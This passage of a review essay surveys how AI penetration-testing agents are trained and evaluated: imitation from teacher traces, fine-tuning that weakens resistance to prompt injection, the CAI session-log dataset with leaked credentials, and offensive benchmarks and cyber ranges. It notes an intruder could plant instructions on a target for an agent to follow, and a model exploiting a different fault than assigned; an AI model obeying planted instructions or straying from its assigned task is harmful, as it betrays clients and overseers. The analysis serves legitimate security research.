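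Imagine many small libraries like the one in the earlier example, each with two servers, one of them weak. Nothing shows at first which one it is. A teacher that knows the solution goes straight to the weak server. The student can't tell which server that is, so the best it can do is pick each one half the time. When it picks the sound one, it has no example of giving up and moving on, because the teacher never made that mistake. A teacher without the solution has to look around first, and the student can copy that because looking around depends only on what both of them can see.

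Normann and colleagues give a similar explanation, crediting the unaided teacher's exploration and recovery from mistakes. But the amount of reasoning in the traces made a bigger difference than whether the teacher had the solution. When the teacher didn't have it, traces with full reasoning led to a success rate 16.8 points higher than traces with none.

This comparison covers only the imitation stage, and the advantage may not last. In an earlier version of the work, *Post-Training Local LLM Agents for Linux Privilege Escalation with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the researchers used a different teacher and gave it the solutions because it didn't succeed often enough without them. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on that teacher's traces scored 95.8% on the 12 scenarios, succeeding in three more runs than its successor. This suggests that reinforcement learning can make up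 for weaker traces, but it doesn't show that the solutions helped, because other parts of the training also differed.

If the finding carries over to people, the most useful human trace would be a first-hand record that includes what the tester was thinking at each step. A tester at work, like the teacher without the solution, doesn't yet know the answer, whereas the author of a walkthrough does. An automatic log of the tester's commands would correspond to a trace with no reasoning.

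### Dependence on a familiar interface

Traces teach a model which names and formats to use as well as what to do. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) devised a method called PIPE to separate the two. They renamed the actions available to an agent, still fully described what each one did, and changed nothing else about the task. They applied PIPE to 16 environments, including simulated households, databases and online shops, but did not include a penetration test.

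Some trained agents scored far lower after the researchers renamed the actions. AgentLM, a 70-billion-parameter model, scored 50.2 in a shopping environment with the original names, 2.3 with synonyms and 0 with meaningless symbols. In another shopping environment, where "click" had become "press", a trained agent kept trying to click even though the environment listed the valid actions. Untrained models mostly handled the new names, although GPT-5 mini's score fell from 36.2 to 1.25 when the shopping actions had meaningless names.

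The damage from renaming varied widely between tasks. Training on traces raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a newer model, from 10.8 to 86.4 in a shopping environment, and it still scored at least 80 after the renaming. In a simulated household, training raised its score from 46 to 51, but with new names the trained model scored about 37, worse than the untrained model's score of about 50.

Gu and colleagues also offered some agents each action under both its old name and a new one. For each task, they divided the agent's uses of old names by its uses of new ones, adding a small constant to both counts to avoid division by zero. They then took the geometric mean over all tasks, so a score of 1 means no preference. In the household environment, AgentLM scored 9.9, a strong preference for the names from its training. In the shopping environment it scored 0.93, which is almost no preference, even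 though it had rarely succeeded there when only the new names were available.

All three security projects used the same tools in training and testing, so part of their gains may come from familiarity with the harness. One result in *Cyber-Zero* hints at this. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on software-engineering traces solved none of the security challenges. The researchers attribute this to programming skills not carrying over to security, but they also found that the model failed to follow basic instructions. After training on the simulated sessions, it solved 16.7%, nearly the same as a general model of the same size with the same training (16.8%).

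When the researchers shortened the instructions in the Linux experiment, the untrained model's success rate fell from 42.1% to as low as 21.7%, while PrivEsc-LLM's stayed between 88.3% and 91.7%. Training made the model less sensitive to the wording of the task, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the researchers did not rename the model's tools, and a company's own tools will rarely match the ones in a training set.

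### Weaker safety behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on security material can also weaken its resistance to misuse. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) trained seven open-weight models on 54,928 pairs of security instructions and responses. They attacked the models with hostile prompts in ten categories and scored each model's resistance from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). Every model's score fell in every category. The largest drop, from 0.95 to 0.15, was in Llama 3.1 8B's resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. The same model's accuracy on a 10,000-question security test rose from 71.25% to 88.50%.

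Prompt injection is a particular problem for a penetration-testing agent because the agent reads whatever the target machine displays. An intruder who had already broken into the machine could leave instructions there for the agent to follow.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to traces, because the dataset consists of single questions and answers and the researchers deliberately included malicious content. ElZemity and colleagues say they can't tell whether that content or some underlying weakness in the models caused the damage. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) suggests that malicious content isn't necessary, since fine-tuning on harmless material, including medical and programming data, also weakened models' safety behaviour. Reformatting the answers could weaken or strengthen the effect. A developer could therefore remove everything alarming from a set of traces and still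 end up with a less safe model.

### Training that did not help

Training on machine traces doesn't always help much. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), researchers tried to make an open-weight model as good as possible at hacking, to see how dangerous it could become if misused. They included a stronger model's successful attempts at CTF challenges in the training data, but the open-weight model barely improved. This didn't surprise them, because it had already been trained extensively as a general agent. Letting it search the web didn't help much either. It didn't try to search in 74% of cases, and searching led to progress in only 4%.

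In the other experiments, the models that gained most from traces were small or had little training as agents. Traces may mainly teach a model to work step by step with tools. If so, they would be less useful for models that can already do this, and would become less valuable each year as developers build these skills into their models from the start.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tests agents on defensive work, in which they investigate records of an attack and answer questions about it. Fine-tuning versions of GPT-4o on 253 successful machine traces hardly changed accuracy on the incidents in the training set, but lowered it on two held-out incidents, from 0.293 to 0.241 and from 0.364 to 0.091. The second drop may rest on very few questions, since the figures match 4 and then 1 correct answers out of 11, and the researchers call the experiment preliminary. Still, the result fits those from other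 small datasets. CTF-Dojo's 14-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 20.1% before training and 19.8% after training on 100 traces.

### What human traces could still add

None of these projects compared a model trained on both human and machine traces with one trained on machine traces alone. Their results suggest where human traces would add little, but don't directly measure how much they add.

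In the Linux experiment, a program could create as many practice machines as the researchers wanted and check every result, and the teacher nearly always succeeded. Under those conditions, human traces probably add little. The PrivEsc-LLM training cost about $121, which would not buy many hours of a professional's time. People still contributed by choosing the ten families of weakness, and the model did badly on the one family they left out. To improve the model, it would probably be more useful to ask an expert for new kinds of practice machine than for recordings of the expert at work.

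Human traces should be more useful where machine teachers often fail, since a teacher that rarely succeeds produces few successful traces to copy. CTF-Dojo's teachers solved more challenges when given human walkthroughs. He and colleagues list long, multi-stage attacks and the shortage of good training data among the field's main open problems, and argue that researchers can't solve them separately. However, this kind of advantage can disappear quickly. The first teacher in the Linux experiment needed the solutions, but a later one did not.

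The case for human traces is more lasting for behaviour that a program can't easily check. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, argues that a reward alone does not specify an operator's real goals, failures, corrections and safety boundaries. He has an interest in this argument because he is presenting a large collection of such traces for partners and selected customers. He also cites the drop in Llama's safety score as a drawback of synthetic data compared with real operators' data, but ElZemity and colleagues did not train a model on operators' data for comparison.

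His main point still looks right. A program can confirm that an agent gained control of a server but can't easily judge whether the agent should have asked the client first. An agent rewarded for successful break-ins would have no reason to leave a doubtful machine alone, as the library tester did. A developer could write explicit rules about scope and penalise the agent for breaking them in practice networks, which might be enough when the boundaries are clear. When they are unclear, the developer first has to know what a careful professional would do, and human traces could show that if they record the reasons for holding back.

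Those decisions don't matter to someone who only wants to break in. A criminal with a capable open-weight teacher model could do without human traces for narrow tasks like the Linux task. A legitimate tester has more use for human traces, because a client needs an agent that stops when it should.

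## Logs of practitioners at work with AI tools

Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, has collected far more first-hand traces than any of the training experiments used. It distributes CAI (Cybersecurity AI), a harness that lets a user direct a language model to test or attack computer systems. CAI is free for research and by default sends the company a log of every session. Mayoral-Vilches reports 230,935 session logs with about 26 million user prompts, recorded over 428 days between March 2025 and May 2026.

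A full log records, in order, what the user asked for, which tool the model ran, what the tool returned, and what the user asked for next. It includes the failed steps that most walkthroughs leave out. It includes the user's reasons only if the user typed them, and most prompts are too short for that, with half at 75 characters or fewer.

### What the totals count

Many of the sessions may not show a practitioner at work. About 68,000 (30%) ran under an administrator account or an unidentified username, and Mayoral-Vilches says these typically come from sources such as internal lab machines and automated test systems. Named users outside the company ran 156,203 sessions, and its own team ran 6,286. Some users were also running research experiments. More than 400,000 model calls went to experimental versions of one small open-weight model, including one labelled "pentestr1", apparently after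 the Pentest-R1 project.

The number of distinct prompts is unknown. The phrases "continue working" and "based on previous" appear 2.6 million and 2.5 million times, which suggests that people or scripts repeatedly sent a stock message. One leaked access token appears 1,023 times in three sessions by the same user. Mayoral-Vilches recommends removing near-duplicates before training, but doesn't estimate how many prompts would remain.

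The number of contributors and where they live are also unclear. The logs came from 16,768 internet addresses, but one person can use several addresses and an office can share one. The geolocation service placed 12,730 of them at a single default point in Vitoria-Gasteiz, the Spanish city where Alias Robotics is based. Mayoral-Vilches reports that 85.7% of contributors are in Europe after removing that point. This can't be right, because removing it would leave about 4,000 addresses and he counts 12,284 as European.

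The software also changed during the collection period. From September 2025 the logs came from CSI, a second product, which according to Alias Robotics also connects to general programming agents such as Claude Code. Logs in CSI's first format are not traces, because they held only the start, end and totals of each session, with the conversation stored elsewhere. Mayoral-Vilches doesn't say how many of the 230,935 logs have this format.

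The average prompt grew from about 150 characters to between 400 and 1,300 after the switch. He sees this as a sign that security work is becoming more automated, but the new software could explain much of the increase. The median stayed between 50 and 140 characters throughout, so the typical prompt hardly changed.

### What the prompt categories show

Mayoral-Vilches classified the prompts with four automatic rules. A prompt can fall into several categories or none.

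| Category | Prompts | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 9,469,362 | 36.4% |
| Business or integration value | 7,144,999 | 27.5% |
| Attacker intent | 5,220,028 | 20.1% |
| Defensive | 1,152,054 | 4.4% |

He concludes that offensive and attacker-intent prompts together make up most of the dataset. Their shares add up to 56.5%, but that sum counts prompts that are in both categories twice. The combined share is below half if more than 6.5% of all prompts are in both, and only 36.4% if every attacker-intent prompt is also offensive.

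Mayoral-Vilches also divides offensive prompts into eight kinds of activity, such as reconnaissance and exploitation, and the eight counts add up to exactly 5,220,028. The "attacker intent" label, which covers a fifth of the prompts, therefore seems to mean that a prompt mentioned one of these activities. It doesn't show that the prompt came from a criminal, since an authorised tester carries out most of these activities on an ordinary job. Reconnaissance alone makes up 35.5% of the total. Alias Robotics' *Datasets* (2026), a sales page, instead attributes the labels to the company's honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers), but the paper describes only the automatic rules.

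He doesn't compare the rules' results with human judgements, so their error rate is unknown. His count of security tools shows how inaccurate simple word matching can be. The top result is nc, a small networking utility, with 6.95 million mentions, four times as many as nmap, a popular network scanner. Yet the utility's full name, netcat, appears fewer than 100,000 times. The count probably picked up the letters "nc" inside ordinary words such as "function" and "since".

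The 23,147 "target domains" are also less informative than the name suggests, because they are simply sites whose addresses appear in the logs. They include YouTube, software documentation and the US government's database of known software vulnerabilities, which the classifier labels as government and military. CTF and training platforms account for less than 1% of the address mentions, and Mayoral-Vilches takes this as evidence that the work was realistic. But 24% of the mentions are private network addresses, which could belong to a client's office or to a practice lab.

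He also ranks known software faults by how often they appear in prompts and calls the top one, a 2019 fault, the "most-weaponised", but a mention in a prompt doesn't show that anyone used the fault in an attack. Five of the top ten are faults in JavaScript packages, and all five first appeared in the logs within four weeks in early 2026. A few projects, or scan reports that users pasted into their prompts, could account for that.

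Some sessions appear criminal. Mayoral-Vilches describes one in which a user spent about an hour and a half asking for help with every stage of an attack on a single application, in terms that no legitimate client would have approved. He presents it as a criminal working faster with AI, but he quotes only the requests and doesn't show that any of them succeeded. The requests also cover so many unrelated technologies that they could be test prompts for finding out what a model refuses to do. In another session, the user seems to have been a vigilante attacking a site associated with illegal trade. The logs don't record whether users had permission, so they can't be used to measure how common such sessions are.

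### Whose expertise the logs contain

The company's sales page calls the dataset "the largest corpus of expert-generated trajectories", but nobody tested the users' skill, and they selected themselves by installing the tool. The introduction to the software, Alias Robotics' *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)*, offers a video course for "complete beginners" and a tutorial called "My first Hack". It also says that professional or commercial users need a separate licence, so a tester working for paying clients isn't supposed to use the free version. Some users may be experts, but the dataset has no field that identifies them.

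Even an expert user leaves most of the work to the model. Imitation learning trains a model to copy each action, aₜ, given everything that came before it, hₜ. Unlike in a trace of an expert working by hand, a language model chose most of the actions in a CAI log, and the user's instructions are part of hₜ. A model trained in the usual way on these logs would therefore learn mainly to act like other language models under human direction.

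Three models account for about a third of the calls: Alias Robotics' own alias1 (15.0%), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (13.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-4o (4.8%). According to the sales page, Alias Robotics trains all its models on the dataset by default. If it doesn't filter out the sessions that used alias1, it is training new models partly on the output of an older one.

People contribute to these logs through their instructions, particularly their corrections. Suppose the library tester from the earlier example had used CAI. The log might show the model searching the first server for faults until the tester told it to try the second. This is useful because it shows when a person thought the search was no longer worthwhile. But a beginner might have given the same instruction out of impatience, and a developer learning from corrections has to know which ones were good. The tester's decision to leave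 the third machine alone would appear only if the model had proposed attacking it or the tester had mentioned it.

Mayoral-Vilches suggests several ways to train on the dataset but reports no experiments with them. To support training models to copy traces, he credits supervised fine-tuning with most of the gain in the Pentest-R1 experiment, but that gain came from rewarding the model for matching the experts' commands.

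Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in the logs appearing useful. The company licenses the dataset, and its paper *CAI* advertises a paid version of the tool that includes use of the company's models. This is a reason to want independent evidence of the data's quality.

### Secrets in the logs

Mayoral-Vilches searched the prompts for passwords, keys and other credentials, and found at least one in 1,059 sessions (0.46%). The most widespread were login tokens, found in 572 sessions, and OpenAI project keys, found in 256 sessions under 112 usernames. People often pasted a whole settings file, including the keys, so that the agent could continue its work.

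In 0.76% of sessions (1,758), some of which are also in the first group, users pasted what he calls production identifiers, such as the names of internal servers and storage areas. By volume, most of the internal names are harmless, because they are standard names used by common server software or belong to practice labs. The clearest cases are 68 sessions that name 59 cloud storage areas, mostly belonging to software, finance and healthcare organisations.

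These figures probably miss much of the sensitive material. An automated search can recognise a key with a standard format, but not a password in the middle of a sentence or a description of a hospital's unpatched vulnerability. Mayoral-Vilches also counted only material in prompts, but the logs also contain the output of the agent's tools, which would include any data the agent took from a target.

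The company removes the fields that identify a session's user before it delivers any data. It leaves the recipient to remove credentials and other secrets, and supplies instructions for doing so. A recipient who skips that step would have working credentials for any account in the logs whose owner hasn't changed them. A model trained on the uncleaned logs might memorise some of these credentials and reveal them later.

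When a user works with a hosted model, the model's provider also receives the secrets. Mayoral-Vilches warns that a few large providers are accumulating details of live targets and attacks from across the industry, and that a breach at one of them could cause damage on a national scale. He proposes that each organisation run a specialised model on its own machines, the kind his company sells. His warning is reasonable, but his company's archive carries the same risk.

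### Consent from users and their clients

The software collects this data unless the user turns collection off. Mayoral-Vilches says that users can disable it entirely and that the software's documentation includes instructions. According to the introduction to CAI, a setting disables "some of the data collection features". The two documents may describe different versions, but a user who read only the introduction could not be sure that the setting stopped all collection.

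The introduction is also vague about what the company collects. The logs contain the full text of prompts, replies and tool output, but the introduction lists the user's name and internet address, patterns of tool use, and "model interactions and token usage statistics". Readers could easily take the last item to mean usage figures.

Alias Robotics relies on legitimate interest rather than consent as its legal basis. It cites Article 6(1)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets an organisation process personal data when this is necessary for a legitimate interest, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh it. The company says that its interest is maintaining and improving security tools, and that it applies the law's safeguards for research. That interest plausibly covers finding faults in CAI, but less plausibly covers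 licensing people's session logs to other companies. The company also says on its sales page that "operators control retention, residency and consent", which is hard to reconcile with collection that is on by default.

Mayoral-Vilches also argues that researchers get the tool free and contribute data instead of paying, and that using it contributes to public research because it came out of an EU-funded programme. The European Innovation Council confirms that it supported the company. Both arguments concern the person who installs the software, but other people's interests are also at stake.

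A client who hires a tester agrees to the test and usually expects the results to stay confidential. If the tester leaves CAI's default setting on, Alias Robotics receives a record of the client's weaknesses. The library in the earlier example would not know that a description of its outdated server had left the tester's machine, and would have no setting to change. The GDPR offers limited help because it protects personal data, and a server's version number usually isn't personal. The client's protection depends mainly on its contract with the tester, which Alias Robotics never sees. People whose systems a user attacked without permission have no such contract.

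### Records from training platforms

Companies that run online security courses and practice ranges are better placed to record people working by hand, because they control the machines and can log what a learner types. The records would come mostly from learners on practice targets, but they would still show a person choosing each action, making mistakes and recovering from them. The value of these records has already led to a dispute.

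TryHackMe is one of the largest such platforms. One of its founders advertised for a partner to start a company that would build an AI penetration tester, and OffSeq's *Wanted* reproduces the advertisement. The ad lists "an enormous proprietary training dataset" among the new company's advantages and refers to "the data TryHackMe has". It doesn't specify whether the data is course material or records of what users did.

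Users later objected to NoScope, an AI project linked to TryHackMe, because they suspected it had been trained on their work. TryHackMe replied in March 2026 that it had "never used TryHackMe user data to train any AI models". It admitted that it should have been clearer about NoScope and promised to ask for explicit consent before using user data to improve a specific product. Hacklido, a site for security enthusiasts, reported in *TryHackMe Responds to AI Data Controversy* (2026) that the reply left many of its members with more questions.

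Other platforms have taken different positions. Hackviser's *We Will Never Use Your Data to Train AI* announced new terms under which the company will never train AI on users' solutions, commands or techniques, or sell them to anyone else for that purpose. It argued that a model trained on this data "could one day replace you". Hack The Box's *HTB Coach and your data* says the company runs and improves its AI tutor using learners' prompts, the tutor's replies, feedback and quiz results, which it describes as anonymised. Improving the tutor could mean training a model or just rewriting the tutor's instructions.

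### Bug-bounty reports

In a bug-bounty programme, an organisation invites outside researchers to look for faults in its systems and pays them for valid reports. A report normally explains how to reproduce the fault, so it resembles a walkthrough of a real system. The programme's rules define which systems researchers may test. Platforms such as HackerOne manage these programmes for many organisations and hold large private archives of reports.

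HackerOne launched a testing service that combines AI agents with human experts, and researchers asked whether the company had trained the agents on their reports. According to SC Media, a security news outlet, chief executive Kara Sprague replied that the company does not train generative AI, either itself or through others, on researchers' submissions or customers' confidential data. SC Media also reports that two competitors, Bugcrowd and Intigriti, said they have policies against training AI models on researchers' data.

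HackerOne's written commitments differ slightly. Singh and Prins (2026), in *Responsible AI at HackerOne*, say the company does not train or improve models on "confidential customer or researcher data". This could leave room for training on reports that a customer has agreed to publish. In the documentation for Hai, its AI system, HackerOne says it doesn't train or fine-tune models with any customer or researcher data. Outsiders can't check either promise because they can't see what the company trains on.

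A promise not to train on researchers' reports also leaves other uses open. Singh and Prins explain that HackerOne's agents read these reports during a task, and that some try to turn a report into a working demonstration of the fault. The company says that its outside AI suppliers keep none of this data. That may reassure researchers who worry about confidentiality, but it does less for those who worry about being replaced, since an agent can use a report without being trained on it.

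Researchers can also respond by publishing less. Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's attack-simulation team, predicts in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that practitioners will share their most advanced work in private groups. He argues that turning a published technique into a working attack once took skill and time, which gave defenders a head start, and that models trained on public research are shortening that delay. He says some conference speakers already describe techniques without releasing all the code.

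This is one practitioner's forecast, based on examples rather than figures. If he is right, new attack techniques will take longer to reach criminals through public models, but newcomers to the profession and defenders outside the private groups will have less to learn from. Developers who rely on public walkthroughs will also fall behind companies that can record their own users.

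## Benchmarks and cyber ranges

Whatever data an agent was trained on, testers measure what it can do by having it attack systems set up for that purpose. They began testing language models with single capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. They later added known vulnerabilities in real software and then whole networks, largely because models kept solving the existing tests.

### From puzzles to real software

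Cybench, the set of 40 professional CTF challenges that Kong and colleagues used, quickly became too easy to separate the leading models, though it can still rank small ones. Their trained model solved six of the challenges in 2025, with three tries at each. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, solved 93% on the first try, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026).

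The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, writes its own challenges and grades them by the experience a person would need to solve them. The top level requires ten or more years in security. According to AISI, no model could complete a task at that level before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

Other benchmarks use faults that researchers have already found in real programs. In CyberGym (2025), the model reads a description of a fault and has to trigger it. Triggering a fault proves that it exists, but an attacker usually has to exploit it as well. CVE-Bench tests exploitation in web applications. OpenAI has retired both CVE-Bench and its own CTF set because recent models have saturated them (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

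One of the replacements is ExploitBench, which contains 41 known faults in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each of 16 milestones between reaching the faulty code and running code of its own choice on the target. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, got full marks. OpenAI thinks the model's memory of published faults may have inflated the score. On one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned fault, recalled a different published one, and exploited that one instead.

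OpenAI therefore built a second version from faults disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, lists a score of 39.0% on it. The drop from 100% can't be attributed entirely to memory, because the two scores may not be counted the same way. ExploitBench credits the best of five attempts, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of successful code execution, which may be a stricter count. A third benchmark, ExploitGym, has 869 challenges and gives no credit for partial progress or for getting in through the wrong fault.

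ExploitBench and ExploitGym both specify which vulnerability the model should attack. FrontierCyber, run by the security lab Irregular, is closer to a professional's job, since its targets are current software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. Irregular also runs CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage attacks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both of Irregular's benchmarks.

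| Test | What the score counts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Milestones reached, best of five attempts | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench with faults from June to August 2026 | Code execution on the target | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | Complete attacks through the intended fault | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| FrontierCyber | Challenges solved | 38% (86 of 226) | 15% (34 of 226) |
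| CyScenarioBench | Average success on multi-stage attacks | 59% | 27% |

Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were poor. Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Astra also did better on Hard (39%) than on Medium (30%). Human judgment of difficulty seems to be a weak predictor of how well a model will do, except perhaps at the highest level, where neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges.

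The two organisations also disagreed about how well Astra performs against strong defences. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra broke through the protections of a widely used browser after a total of 41 hours of work, and gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system after 12 hours. OpenAI let the model run up to 64 helper agents at once and search the web, whereas Irregular's test systems had no public internet access. The targets probably differed too. Based on its results, OpenAI placed Astra in the "Critical" category for cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached.

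### Once or every time

A solved task can mean that the agent solves it reliably or that it got there once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a task has about a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. On CyScenarioBench, Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The number of scenarios solved at least once matters more for an intruder who can keep trying without being noticed, while the average success rate matters more if a failed attempt alerts the target's owner.

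Even an average needs many runs to be reliable. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) tested four models a hundred times each against the same machine, which had three weak services. One model broke into all three services in 61 runs, none in 31, and one or two in the other eight, so a single run would probably have made it look either excellent or useless.

Small gaps between leading models deserve the same suspicion. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI later scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview at 68.6%. That 2.8-point gap is smaller than the difference between this Mythos Preview score and the 73% AISI had published for it earlier.

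### Whole machines and networks

A CTF challenge gives the player a target known to be vulnerable. In a test published in June 2026, researchers instead gave agents 300 servers, each running one weak service alongside one or three secure ones, without saying which was weak. The agents had general security tools and no prior knowledge of the targets. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reports that the 19 models' success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%, or from about 32 to 208 servers if each model tried every server once.

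This design partly addresses the objection that practice targets don't make an agent find the weak spot among many sound ones, as a real tester must. But every server had a weak spot, so an agent lost nothing by refusing to give up. The scores also measure only how well an agent gets into one server at a time, whereas an intruder in a company network has to move from machine to machine and remember what they found on each one.

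AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" that simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in from outside.

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 had done so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had completed "The Last Ones", the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts.

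A modest improvement at each step can greatly raise an agent's chance of finishing a long task, which helps explain why these results arrived so suddenly. If any mistake ended the attempt, an agent that got each of the 32 steps right 93% of the time would finish about one attempt in ten, and at 98.4% it would finish about six in ten.

The range is easier than a real company network because nobody is defending it, tripping an alarm carries no penalty, and its builders put in a route to the end. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges, includes defensive software on the target machines. Frontier systems got past some of that software and also found weaknesses the designers had not intended.

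Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put AI defenders into existing ranges against an AI attacker. With no defender, the attacker captured between 41% and 100% of its targets, depending on the range. In a military scenario, it took over all 16 machines when unopposed and none when facing a defender. In a simulated company, the defender reduced the number of machines lost by 45% and slowed the attacker by a factor of three.

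The abstract gives the attacker's success against defenders as 0–55%, but that range omits the result for a smaller defending model, alias2-mini. In the simulated company, alias2-mini spotted the attacker ten times faster than the larger defender did, but it locked itself out and lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which has a commercial interest in AI defenders. Their comparison is still useful because it holds the network constant, and it suggests that scores from undefended ranges are a poor guide to how an attacker would perform on a monitored network.

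### Losing track between stages

The best models do well on ranges, but much of the published research reports weaker results. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) summarises a review of 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino. They found that agents often handle single stages well but lose track when they move to the next. Agents mix up which password belongs to which machine, rely on expired sessions, or accept plausible output as proof that an action worked. When agents fail to move from one machine to another, the reviewers usually attribute the failure to an outdated picture of the network. On PentestEval, one benchmark they cite, only 31% of attempts succeeded from start to finish.

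In the earlier library test, an agent might find a password on the first server, try it on the second an hour later, and conclude that the second server is secure when the administrator has only changed the password. A human tester would probably have noted where and when they found the password.

The newest range results show that this weakness isn't a fixed limit. An agent that finishes a 32-step attack across four parts of a network in six or seven attempts out of ten must be keeping most of its facts straight. Many of the 111 studies presumably tested older models. The harness also matters. According to the review, Incalmo, a research system for attacks on several machines, reached its targets in 37 of 40 practice networks, while the best of the systems it was compared with did so in 3.

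However, the weakness remains. Astra failed about four in ten attempts on CyScenarioBench. When weaker models stall partway through "The Last Ones", AISI can't tell whether they lack the skill for the next step or have lost track of the plan.

Failure on single steps can be misleading too. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can turn a plain-language request into one exact command for a security tool. Without hints, no open-weight model got more than 42% exactly right. Yet one of them, GLM-5.2, reaches step 11 of "The Last Ones" on average. An agent at work can read an error message and correct its command, but KaliBench allows only one answer.

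The reviewers recommend practices that suit a professional test better than a break-in. Before an agent tries a password it has found, they want a record of the password's source, its owner and the machines the agent may try it on. They also want testing systems to undo every change the agent made, and evaluators to measure the clean-up. None of the main scores described here rewards these practices.

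### How far open-weight models lag

The scores of open-weight models matter most for misuse risk because no company can withdraw the models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on AISI's tests as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The gap was wider for DeepSeek V4-Pro on "The Last Ones", where it fell short of a closed model released seven months earlier.

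Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, got further. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average and finished the range once in ten attempts. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to finish the range, only about three months after a closed model first did so in April, but the best closed models were by then far more reliable.

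Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing attacks on software. It scored 32% on ExploitBench and never managed to run its own code, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. Kimi K3 would therefore be a greater threat to a small, weakly defended company than to a browser maker.

Price also favours open-weight models. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if DeepSeek has some chance of success, and on average its attempts fell well short of the end of the range.

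Anyone can retrain an open-weight model or build a better harness for it after testing ends. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), by a Princeton team led by Boyi Wei, found that an adversary with a fixed computing budget could improve an agent's capability by more than 40%, according to a summary by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. The score at release is therefore better read as a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI says it made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so its figures probably understate their capability slightly.

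### Rating tasks by an expert's time

A score of 60% on one benchmark can't be compared with 60% on another. Time horizons are an attempt at a common scale. Testers first establish how long each task takes a human expert. They then measure how a model's success rate changes with task length, and estimate the length at which the model would succeed, say, 80% of the time.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble AISI's. The model itself could take much less or much more time.

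AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon's doubling time, d, was 8 months, which means the horizon grows almost threefold in a year. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Software engineering results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, so the pace doesn't seem to be specific to AISI's tasks.

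The size of any recent model's horizon is much less certain than the trend. AISI timed people on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses of how long the rest would take. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks can't be used to measure the upper limit of its ability.

When measuring horizons, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, because without a limit models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. On the ranges it allows up to 100 million. The published horizons are reasonable for comparing one model with the next, but an attacker willing to pay for more tokens would get further.

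### Grading against an expert's walkthrough

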